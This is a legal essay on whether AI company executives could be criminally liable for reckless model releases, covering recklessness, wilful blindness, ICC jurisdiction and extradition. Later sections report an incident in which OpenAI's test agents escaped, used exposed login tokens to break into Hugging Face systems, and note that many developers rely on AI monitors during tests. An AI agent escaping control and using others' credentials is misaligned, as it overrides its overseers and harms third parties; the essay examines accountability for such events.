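The law is unsettled on whether to count the whole risk of a release or only the risk it adds to that of a rival's release. Once people have died, the rival's plans are a poor defence on causation, because a killer cannot escape liability by showing that someone else was about to kill the same victim. Under the Model Penal Code, however, jurors deciding whether the defendant was reckless must consider the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the defendant, which could include a rival's imminent release. The most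 workable approach would be to count the whole risk when deciding whether it was substantial, and to consider the rival only as a possible justification, if there is evidence that the defendant's release would displace the rival's.

If developers could excuse a risk by showing that others ran it too, five developers could each point to the other four and none would be responsible. Judges have long distrusted this kind of reasoning in civil cases. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can lag behind reasonable care.

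Industry practice may still influence a criminal jury. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in the deaths of three young women whose Pinto caught fire. Ford had argued that the car was comparable to other small cars of its time.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the decision and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An executive who followed those steps would have a much better defence than one who said only that the company was in a race.

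### What a leader's public warnings prove

English law on awareness of risk comes from *R v G & R*, a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who started a fire. According to E-lawresources, they lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. The lower courts followed an earlier case, *R v Caldwell* (1982), which treated people as reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious risk.

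The House of Lords overruled Caldwell and quashed the convictions. The judges thought it neither moral nor just to convict someone because another person would have seen the danger, according to a law report in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. A defendant must have been aware of the risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew about.

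The leaders of frontier developers could hardly claim that they had never considered the possibility of catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent.

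But these warnings are about AI in general, and a jury would have to decide what the leader knew about one release. *People v. Hall* helps the defence. The Colorado Supreme Court held that judges must look at the specific conduct that created the danger, such as driving a truck with failing brakes, and not at a general activity like driving a truck. The owner of a haulage company knows that trucks kill people every year, but that knowledge doesn't make it reckless to send out a well-maintained one.

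The risk from a particular release may be much smaller than a leader's overall estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose a leader gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade and expects 100 frontier releases in that time. Spread evenly, the risk is about 0.1 per cent per release. That is 10 expected deaths per release if the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and about eight million if it would cause human extinction. But the leader may sincerely believe that today's models are safe and that the danger will come from later ones, or from less careful companies.

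A public warning is therefore good evidence that a leader understood the kind of harm AI could do, but only weak evidence that the leader was aware this model might do it. If a court ignores a leader's general fears about AI, it should also ignore general hopes that AI will cure cancer, unless the model in the case would help cure it.

Specific warnings are much stronger evidence, even if they are disputed. Suppose the testers put the risk at 10 per cent, and the chief executive thinks the model poses no risk but gives the testers a one in ten chance of being right. The chief executive then believes there is a 1 per cent risk. An executive who knows that competent colleagues are worried can deny being aware of the risk only by claiming to have been sure that they were wrong.

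### A sincere belief in safeguards

An executive who honestly believed that the safeguards had removed the danger was not aware of a risk and so was not reckless. One who believed that they had only reduced it could still be reckless. In Chief Constable of Avon v Shimmen (1986), a martial arts student showing off to his friends broke a shop window with a kick that he meant to stop just short of the glass. He said he thought he had eliminated as much risk as possible by planning to miss by two inches. The court held that he was reckless because he had recognised a risk and gone ahead after only reducing it.

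Frontier developers usually describe their safeguards as reducing risk. A chief executive who approved a document accepting the remaining danger was aware of that danger, so the dispute would be over whether it was large enough and whether the benefits justified it. The quality of the safeguards would then matter a great deal, whereas Shimmen's two-inch margin did not help him because he had no good reason to kick at the window at all.

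Jurors can also doubt that the belief was sincere. *People v. Hall* allows them to infer awareness from a defendant's training and from what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have understood. Hall's coach had taught him to ski safely, which made it harder to believe that he did not see the danger. Most heads of frontier developers have had years of briefings on how safeguards fail. But if the jury concludes that the defendant did not notice the risk, it must acquit of recklessness, however obvious the risk was.

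### Choosing not to find out

A company can try to preserve its leaders' ignorance. The US Supreme Court considered such an attempt in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the appliance carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied the design. The lawyer found no conflicting patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company.

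The court held that Pentalpha's wilful blindness was equivalent to knowledge, an idea it borrowed from criminal law. Under the court's test, a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that this test may apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

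A frontier developer would come close to Pentalpha's conduct if it hired an outside evaluator, withheld an internal report that the model had helped design a pathogen, and then relied on the evaluator's favourable findings. The case could still meet the requirement of high probability even if catastrophe is unlikely. The executive might have avoided confirming that the model can design pathogens. That capability could be highly probable even if the chance that someone will use it to kill is only 1 per cent.

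Wilful blindness is most useful to prosecutors when an offence requires knowledge. If recklessness is enough, they rarely need it, because an executive who suspects that a model is lethal is already aware of a risk.

The harder case is an executive who long ago arranged never to suspect a danger, for example by telling staff to send test results only to the product team. *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, a critique of Alexander and Ferzan, argues that low awareness of a risk can result from an earlier choice not to pay attention. A prosecutor could focus on that choice. If the executive saw at the time that the arrangement might let a lethal model through, choosing it may have been reckless, even though the executive was unaware of the danger when the model was later released.

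### The ThyssenKrupp fire

In civil-law countries, a defendant who foresaw a death and accepted it acted with *dolus eventualis* and may be guilty of murder. A defendant who foresaw the death but trusted that nobody would die acted with only conscious negligence, which leads to a lesser conviction. Both would generally have been aware of the risk, as recklessness requires.

The prosecution of Harald Espenhahn, who ran ThyssenKrupp's Italian subsidiary, shows how much depends on this distinction. During the Turin fire in 2007, workers were fighting a small blaze when a hydraulic circuit burst and engulfed them in flames. In 2011 a court convicted Espenhahn of voluntary homicide on the basis of *dolus eventualis* and sentenced him to 16 and a half years. He had testified that it was his decision not to carry out fire-prevention work. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reports that the judges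 treated him as aware of his responsibilities but counted his candour in his favour at sentencing. The German broadcaster DW reports that the court also jailed five other managers and fined the company €1 million. It quotes ThyssenKrupp calling the verdict against Espenhahn "incomprehensible and inexplicable".

In 2013, an appeal court reduced the sentence to 10 years (ANSA, 2014) and replaced the homicide conviction with one for manslaughter through conscious negligence. The judges reasoned that Espenhahn had relied on the workers to put out fires, and that he would hardly have accepted a disaster that would cost the company much more than fire protection.

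Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, agreed in 2014 that this was conscious negligence. According to teaching slides from the University of Ferrara, the court now requires that a defendant accepted the harmful event itself, and accepting the risk of it is no longer enough. Judges can test this with Frank's formula, named after a German jurist, by considering whether the defendant would have acted the same way if the harm had been certain. The court treated the formula as one indicator among several, including how far the defendant departed from lawful conduct.

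The result is striking because the appeal court found that Espenhahn knowingly understated the risk of fire to avoid having to take precautions, according to *Business and Human Rights*, a statement by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). Under the Model Penal Code, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. His final sentence in Italy was nine years and eight months, which Germany agreed to enforce only up to its own five-year maximum. In July 2026 the company promoted Espenhahn to run its packaging-steel business, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Thyssenkrupp promuove Harald Espenhahn* (2026).

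The test works perversely for AI, because the worse the possible catastrophe, the easier it is for an executive to deny having accepted it. A chief executive might release a model even if certain it would help a few fraudsters. Almost no chief executive would release one if certain it would kill 10,000 people and destroy the company, and fewer still if it would kill everyone, including the executive's own family. Under a recklessness standard, by contrast, more possible deaths make a given probability harder to justify. In a civil-law country, the realistic charge for a reckless release would therefore be negligent homicide, and crimes that require intention, such as Belgium's version of ecocide, would be a poor model.

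### Who could say what a careful developer would do

Jurors would need some standard for judging a 1 per cent risk. Expert witnesses could explain what a model can do and which safeguards were available, but they would probably disagree about the probability of disaster. One benchmark comes from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. In 2001 it suggested that a major industrial site should have no more than a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If the danger from the release fell mainly within a year, the disaster would be 50 times as likely as that limit allows and would kill 200 times as many people.

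The companies' own safety frameworks are less helpful on this point because they seldom give an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They concentrate on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires, which makes them more useful for showing that a developer skipped a step. If a framework requires a developer to protect a model with certain hacking skills against theft before deploying it, a jury can check whether the protection was in place and need not decide how likely a catastrophe was.

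Relying on these documents is also unfair to developers that write strict rules, because it gives prosecutors more to use against them than against competitors with vague ones. Courts could reduce this unfairness by comparing each framework with other developers' practices and with independent guidance, and by treating compliance as evidence of care that a prosecutor can rebut.

### If gross negligence were enough

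An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that legislatures could lower the mental element of certain crimes to gross negligence or negligence, because the people behind an AI agent may not know what it is doing. In one example, a struggling hospital tells an agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law, and the agent starts inflating bills to the government. Nobody at the hospital has knowingly committed fraud, but someone may have been careless in failing to check.

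For catastrophic risks, a gross negligence standard would mainly extend liability to executives who failed to notice a danger that any competent developer would have seen. Hall was tried for reckless manslaughter, but the jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld that conviction in *People v. Hall* (2002).

The table applies the three standards to executives whose model has killed people. It assumes that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

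| The executive's state of mind | Recklessness | *Dolus eventualis* | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the risk and was willing to accept the deaths | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Saw the risk but trusted that the safeguards would hold | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty if this fell far below reasonable care |
| Never considered the danger | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if any competent developer would have |
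| Studied the evidence and wrongly concluded that there was no danger | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the conclusion was grossly unreasonable |

Leaders of the largest developers often discuss catastrophe, so executives who never considered the danger are more likely to be at small companies that modify a powerful open model and remove its safeguards without understanding what those safeguards prevented. In England, these executives might still escape liability under R v Rose if only tests they never ran would have revealed the danger.

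The last row of the table is the most sensitive to disagreement about the risk. A chief executive who sides with respected sceptics after reading the test results has not fallen far below a reasonable standard, even if the sceptics turn out to be wrong. One who follows the only optimist among twenty advisers because that advice allows the launch may well have.

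## Which court could try the case?

Suppose an American company releases the AI agent in the chemical plant example to customers in many countries. Within a week, the agent opens valves at plants in Kenya, Germany and India, and the escaping gas kills 1,000 people in each country. The chief executive, who had read the testers' report, approved the release in San Francisco and has never visited any of the plants.

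Kenya and Germany belong to the ICC, but the United States, India and China do not. Under its present law, the ICC almost certainly could not convict the executive and would have great difficulty getting the executive to The Hague, though it may seem the natural court for a disaster on this scale.

### Why an accident is not an international crime

The Rome Statute allows the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try four crimes. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes require an armed conflict, and only someone able to direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression.

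That leaves crimes against humanity, which require an attack on civilians. Under Article 7, the attack must follow from the policy of a state or organisation, and the defendant must know of the attack. A company might count as an organisation. In 2010, when the ICC authorised an investigation into election violence in Kenya, most of the judges held that an organisation need not resemble a state. But the company had no policy of attacking the people who lived near chemical plants.

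A prosecutor could argue that the company adopted such a policy by leaving the agent running after the first leak. The Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges apply the definitions of crimes, allows for a policy of deliberate inaction, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if the inaction is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack. An executive's decision to keep the agent running to protect revenue would not meet that test.

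The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes, circulated in draft in March 2025, treats hacking and other digital methods as new ways to commit or assist the court's four existing crimes, and leaves ordinary cybercrime to national courts. If a militia used the company's AI agent to gas a village, the militia's leaders could be guilty of a crime against humanity, and prosecutors could ask whether the executive had helped them.

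### Deaths on a member's territory

If the deaths amounted to one of the four crimes, the executive's American nationality would not necessarily prevent the Court from trying the case. Under Article 12, the Court has jurisdiction if the defendant is a national of a member state or if the conduct occurred on a member's territory. Under Article 13, a member can refer the case, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval. The UN Security Council can also refer a case, regardless of nationality or territory, but the United States and China can each veto a referral.

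The executive would argue that the conduct occurred in California. The ICC's judges faced a similar problem after Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. Bangladesh is a member of the Court, but Myanmar is not. In 2018 the judges held that the Court had jurisdiction over the alleged deportation, because the crime is complete only when the victims cross a border, and they had crossed into Bangladesh. In 2019 another panel authorised an investigation and reasoned, in an example closer to the AI case, that the conduct in a killing can include its consequence, the victim's death.

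On that reasoning, the Court could hear charges over the deaths in Kenya and Germany, although the release took place in California. It could not hear charges over the deaths in India, because neither India nor the United States is a member.

The reasoning would help less with an endangerment offence. Suppose members created a crime of recklessly releasing a lethal model, and the crime was complete at the moment of release. If technicians in Kenya closed the valves in time, the executive would have committed the whole crime in California, and Kenya's membership might not give the Court jurisdiction. The drafters could avoid this gap by making danger to people on a member's territory an element of the crime.

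The US government rejects jurisdiction based on territory when the defendant comes from a non-member, arguing that no international body may try the nationals of a state that has not agreed to it. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller explains this objection and replies that any state may already try foreigners for genocide or crimes against humanity committed anywhere, so states should be able to pool that power in a court. He is less convinced by the Court's own argument in the Myanmar case, which compared its standing towards non-members with that of the United Nations.

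The argument about pooled powers would not support a new AI crime, because states have no agreed power to try reckless software releases wherever they happen. Supporters would need to argue more narrowly that because Kenya, for example, may try a foreigner for killing people in Kenya, it may ask an international court to do so instead.

Even then, the Court's jurisdiction would only be "complementary" to that of national courts, which means that it must stand aside if a country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case. It must also stand aside if that country has investigated and decided not to charge anyone, unless the decision showed that the country was unwilling or unable to prosecute. A serious inquiry by American prosecutors could therefore end the ICC's case without a trial.

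### Why recklessness is not enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*) requires "intent and knowledge" unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a death if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The executive did not mean to kill anyone, so the case would depend on how certain the executive was that people would die.

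ICC judges at first disagreed about whether knowingly risking a crime was enough to convict someone of it. In 2007, when they sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial for using child soldiers, they thought that *dolus eventualis* could be enough. Two years later a different panel rejected both *dolus eventualis* and recklessness in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The panel held that the defendant must have foreseen that the crime was virtually certain to result. Lubanga's trial judges also excluded *dolus eventualis* in 2012, and the appeal judges in his case adopted the virtual-certainty standard in 2014.

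An executive who believed that a release had a 10 per cent chance of killing thousands of people would be reckless in most American states but would not have the mental element that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires. The same would probably be true at 60 per cent.

Article 28 sets a lower standard for people in charge of others. A military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior, such as a chief executive, must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes. The civilian standard fits an executive who ignored a clear warning fairly well.

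In the Bemba case, the judges refused in 2009 to try Bemba as a joint perpetrator because the evidence did not show that he had the intent required by Article 30, but they allowed a charge that he had failed in his duties as a commander. The trial court convicted him in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they thought the trial court had been unrealistic about what a commander in another country could have done.

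But Article 28 applies only if the subordinates themselves committed one of the four crimes. Like the executive, the engineers who released the agent did not intend to kill anyone. And the agent is not a subordinate in the legal sense, because it cannot commit a crime.

### Coco's analysis of AI-enabled crimes

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) is the most detailed study of how these rules apply to AI. Coco works through four hypothetical cases. In the one most like a reckless release, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers.

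Whether the general is guilty depends on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and Coco thinks the general could be guilty under that law. At the ICC, the virtual certainty standard would be a serious obstacle to conviction. The executive, unlike the general, did not act in a war, so a more lenient mental element would not be enough to convict the executive.

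Some scholars would treat the AI as an innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and the human as committing the crime "through another person". Coco finds it more accurate to treat the AI as a tool and the human as the direct perpetrator. The human is a perpetrator either way, so the label makes little difference.

Several people can be joint perpetrators if they share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime and each makes an essential contribution. In a variation on the school case, an analyst hides the weapon's mistakes, an engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike. A launch committee at an AI company divides its work similarly, with one person summarising the tests and another signing the release. But its plan is to sell a product, and nobody could say it was virtually certain to result in murder.

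The Yugoslavia tribunal had a broader doctrine, under which members of a joint criminal plan could be guilty of a further crime that was a foreseeable result of the plan. Some scholars want to use this doctrine for AI. Coco objects that someone must still have committed the further crime, and that a machine cannot commit a crime. The ICC's judges do not use the doctrine.

The same objection applies to charging the executive with aiding the agent, because nobody can aid a crime that no person committed. If a militia had used the agent to gas a village, there would be a crime to aid, but the ICC's rule on aiding requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive whose company sells access to everyone rarely has that purpose.

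A more promising route is Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Coco's example is a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client knowing that the client means to use it for crime. An executive who kept the militia's account open after learning what it planned could be guilty under this provision, but one who had never checked who the customers were would not be.

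Coco concludes that the present rules work well when people deliberately use AI to commit atrocities but less well as systems become more autonomous, and suggests that governments consider lowering the mental element required for liability. Coco also discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal for strict liability when an AI-enabled attack is "ultrahazardous", meaning that reasonable care could not remove the danger, but acknowledges that this would be a major departure from the principles of international criminal law.

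### Whom a new crime would bind

If the ICC's members added an AI crime to the Rome Statute, they could make recklessness sufficient, because Article 30 requires intent and knowledge only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. But under Article 121(5), an amendment to the list of crimes takes effect only for members that ratify it, one year after each does so. The Court may not try the new crime if it is committed by a national of a member that has not ratified the amendment, or on that member's territory.

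Read literally, Article 121(5) protects nationals of member countries better than those of non-members. Suppose Kenya has ratified the amendment adding the AI crime and the United Kingdom, also a member, has not. The court could not try a British executive whose model killed people in Kenya. It could try an American executive for the same conduct, because Article 121(5) does not mention countries outside the treaty, and the deaths in Kenya would be enough to give the court jurisdiction under Article 12.

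ICC members have tried to remove this oddity. When they banned more types of weapon in 2010 and 2017, they recorded their understanding that nationals of non-members would have the same protection as nationals of members that had not ratified the bans. But they put this in the resolutions' preambles, which judges might not treat as binding.

The treaty bars the Court from trying the crime of aggression when it is committed by a non-member's nationals or on its territory, unless the Security Council refers the case. After years of argument, members also resolved in 2017 that nationals of members that had not ratified the aggression amendments were exempt. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), the Court had never investigated the crime.

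Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu want to change the rule so that ratification by either the country where the aggression happened or the defendant's country would be enough. The Assembly did not adopt their proposal, the American Society of International Law reported, and will consider it at a special session in 2029.

The table shows how each of these rules would apply to an AI crime if the deaths happened in Kenya, and Kenya had ratified but the United Kingdom had not.

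| Rule | American executive | British executive |
|---|---|---|
| Article 121(5), read literally | Within jurisdiction | Exempt |
| Article 121(5), with the understanding on weapons | Exempt | Exempt |
| Present rule for aggression | Exempt | Exempt |
| Proposed rule for aggression | Within jurisdiction | Within jurisdiction |

An AI crime that followed the current rule for aggression would exempt the American and Chinese nationals who run most frontier developers. Member states might accept that exemption to avoid a dispute with the United States, but the crime would then have very little effect.

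Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 121(5) covers a crime in a new article, because it refers only to amendments to Articles 5 to 8. Under the treaty's general rule, an amendment binds all members once seven-eighths of them (110 of 125) have ratified it.

Whichever rule applied, Articles 22 and 24 would prevent the Court from convicting anyone for conduct that took place before it became a crime under the treaty. A company that released a model in 2026 could still be at risk if the crime covered omissions and the company left the model running on its own servers after the crime took effect. A company that had published the model's weights in 2026 would be safer, because it could no longer withdraw them.

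### Arrest, sanctions and withdrawals

The ICC has no police force and does not normally hold trials without the defendant. Its members must arrest the suspects it seeks, but, as Suslu points out, it cannot compel the United States, China, India or Russia to hand over suspects or evidence. A 2002 US law forbids any US authority to surrender anyone to the Court. Over the following years, the United States persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to surrender Americans. Kenya and Germany refused, so the executive could be arrested in either country and surrendered to the Court.

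A suspect's protection can disappear when politics at home changes. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the ICC in 2019, while he was president and the Court was examining killings in his campaign against drugs. His successor's government let the police arrest him in 2025. In September 2026 he was in the Court's custody, awaiting trial (Quell, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026). A future American government could in theory change its policy too, but Congress would first have to amend the 2002 statute.

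More immediately, the Court may be unable to keep working. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution. It had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors over the Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The October measures cut the Court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026). The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the United Nations in November that nine of its eighteen judges were under sanctions (Akane, *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations*, 2026).

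The Court can still pay its staff and run its computers because the US Treasury issued temporary licences. The main one lasts 180 days, until early April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department meant this period to give member states time to make progress on American objections to the Court. On 7 December the member states unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington, according to van den Berg's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). Three judges are also suing the US government to overturn the sanctions against them, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports.

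The sanctions would be especially damaging to an AI case because the test results, internal messages and records of what the agent did would mostly be in the United States, as would many of the experts able to interpret them. Once the licences expire, an American laboratory that examined the model for ICC prosecutors could face penalties for dealing with the Court.

Some members are also leaving. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their departure in 2025, and Venezuela and Chad followed in 2026. Quell reports that Chad's announcement came four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership. Hungary had announced plans to leave but decided to stay after a change of government. Withdrawal does not cancel jurisdiction over earlier crimes, so Kenya could not protect the executive by leaving after the leak. It could reduce developers' legal risk from future releases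 by leaving before anything happened.

### Courts where the victims died

Kenya, Germany and India could each charge the executive under their own homicide laws. They would not need to prove an attack on civilians or a state policy, and in most cases they would not need to prove that the deaths were virtually certain.

International law has long allowed a country to try someone who caused deaths there from outside. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey convicted the French officer on watch of manslaughter. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that Turkey could try him because the effects of his alleged negligence had occurred on a Turkish ship. The judges split evenly, so the president's casting vote decided the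 case. A later treaty changed the rule for collisions at sea, but the broader principle still applies.

German law treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where the result occurred, so its law on negligent homicide would cover the executive for the 1,000 deaths in Germany. The maximum sentence for that offence is five years.

Getting the executive into a German courtroom would be harder. Germany would have to ask the United States for extradition, and treaties normally require that the conduct be a serious crime in both countries. Reckless manslaughter would meet that requirement, but a German charge of negligent homicide based on ordinary carelessness might not. The United States can extradite its own citizens, but the Secretary of State can refuse even after a judge has approved the request. China could not extradite a Chinese developer's executives if they were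 Chinese citizens, because Chinese law prohibits it.

India has already tried to prosecute an American chief executive for an industrial disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman and chief executive, flew to Bhopal a few days later. Police arrested him, but they released him on bail within hours and let him leave the country, and he never returned to face trial.

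Indian prosecutors charged Anderson with culpable homicide in 1987, and a court declared him a fugitive in 1992. India did not formally request his extradition until 2003. The US government refused in 2004, saying the request did not meet the extradition treaty's requirements. Anderson died in Florida in 2014.

India was partly responsible for the delay, but its attorney general had also advised in 2001 that an extradition request was unlikely to succeed, partly because of gaps in the evidence linking Anderson personally to the leak. He ran the parent company, while managers in India ran the plant. In 1996 India's Supreme Court had reduced the charges against the Indian managers to causing death by negligence, because it found no evidence that they knew the plant was likely to kill people that night. A court convicted seven of them in 2010 and sentenced each to two years in prison.

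An AI executive who approved the release after reading the testers' report would be much more closely connected to the deaths than Anderson was. But the evidence would still be in the United States, and so would the official who makes the final decision on extradition.

A country that cannot get custody of a suspect may still make it risky for them to travel. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them CIA officers, over the kidnapping of a Muslim cleric in Milan. Portugal arrested one of the officers at Lisbon airport six years later. Such a restriction would affect the head of a global technology company more than a retired intelligence officer, because the executive has offices to visit and governments to lobby abroad.

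### Trials with no link to the disaster

Under universal jurisdiction, a country can try someone for certain grave crimes even if they happened elsewhere and involved none of its citizens. In 2022 a German court used this power to sentence Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity in Damascus. EJIL: Talk! lists genocide, crimes against humanity and grave war crimes among the offences universal jurisdiction covers. A reckless release is none of these, so a French court could not use universal jurisdiction to try the executive for deaths in India.

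A treaty could give courts a similar power over AI. The UN Convention against Torture requires a member that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors. If France joined an AI treaty with the same rule, it would have to act when the executive landed in Paris. The United States would probably object if it had not joined the treaty, as it does to the ICC.

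### A trial in the United States

The simplest place to try the executive is in the United States, where police could make the arrest, courts could order the company to produce its records, and prosecutors wouldn't need an extradition treaty. Under the Model Penal Code, a state can try a homicide if either the defendant's conduct or the death took place there. In a state that follows that rule, a prosecutor could charge the executive with all 3,000 deaths, including those in India.

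California's law is less clear. One statute covers acts in California that lead to a crime elsewhere, but it requires the person to have acted "with intent to commit a crime", which a reckless executive lacks. Another covers people who commit a crime wholly or partly in the state. A prosecutor would have to rely on this broader statute and argue that approving the release in San Francisco was part of a homicide, even though the victims died in Kenya, Germany or India.

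## Could a prosecutor prove awareness and causation?

Most of the prosecution's work would remain after it got the executive into an American courtroom. It would have to prove what the executive personally knew when approving the release, and that the approval led to deaths caused by an agent that chose its own steps. Most of the evidence on both points would be in the company's files.

### Knowledge spread across a company

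In the chemical plant example, the chief executive has read a report that spells out the danger. In a real company, one person rarely knows this much. One engineer may know that an agent has broken out of a test, another may know that it can operate industrial valves, and a manager may know that the launch date leaves no time for repairs. Together they know enough to expect a disaster, but perhaps none of them knows enough alone.

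American prosecutors can prove a company's knowledge by adding together what its employees each knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court held that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. This rule does not apply to individuals, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was personally aware of the risk, however many engineers were worried.

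English judges refused to combine what different employees knew, even to convict a company. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had refused the requests. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O, and several employees with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge stopped the case against the company and its senior staff because there was no evidence that any individual senior person had been reckless. Parliament changed the rule for companies in 2007, but the older law still applies to individuals.

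The Hugging Face intrusion raises the same difficulty. When OpenAI reconstructed the events, it found that agents had used Hugging Face login tokens exposed on the internet as early as 13 May, two months before the break-in. But a record that nobody read at the time doesn't prove awareness. The employees who saw agents reaching the internet in late May were certainly aware of something, as were the on-call staff who looked into an alert on 27 June, but a prosecutor would need to know whether any of them told the people who restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's published account helps little with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

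Sometimes no human may have noticed a warning. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the research group METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions telling the models how to behave. If an AI monitor flags an escape and no employee opens the alert, nobody has consciously disregarded it. The prosecution would then have to prove that whoever chose that way of monitoring saw the danger in it.

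### California's case against OpenAI

A civil suit gives the best idea so far of what the evidence might look like. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco, accusing them of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. No court has tested the allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

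In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Anyone who approves a similar test after that admission will find it hard to deny knowing that agents escape. In a case about the July tests, though, a prosecutor could use only the incidents that the defendant knew about by then, and a jury would want to hear how serious each one was. Under the hearsay rules, a company's admission is evidence against the company, but a prosecutor ordinarily can't use it to prove the facts against an executive who neither made nor adopted it.

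Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. A civil court may not need to determine which it was, but the difference could decide the verdict in a manslaughter trial, because a manager who ignored a sign was aware of it and one who missed it was not. Bonta was less guarded in his newsletter of 22 November, where he wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

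Emails would be better evidence than either phrase, because an email has a date and named recipients, and a reply shows that somebody read it. Months before the intrusion, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. These emails would still be incomplete evidence in a homicide case, since a warning about poor monitoring is not a warning that people may die. Some staff raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), but complaints that old are weaker evidence of what anyone thought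 of a particular test in 2026.

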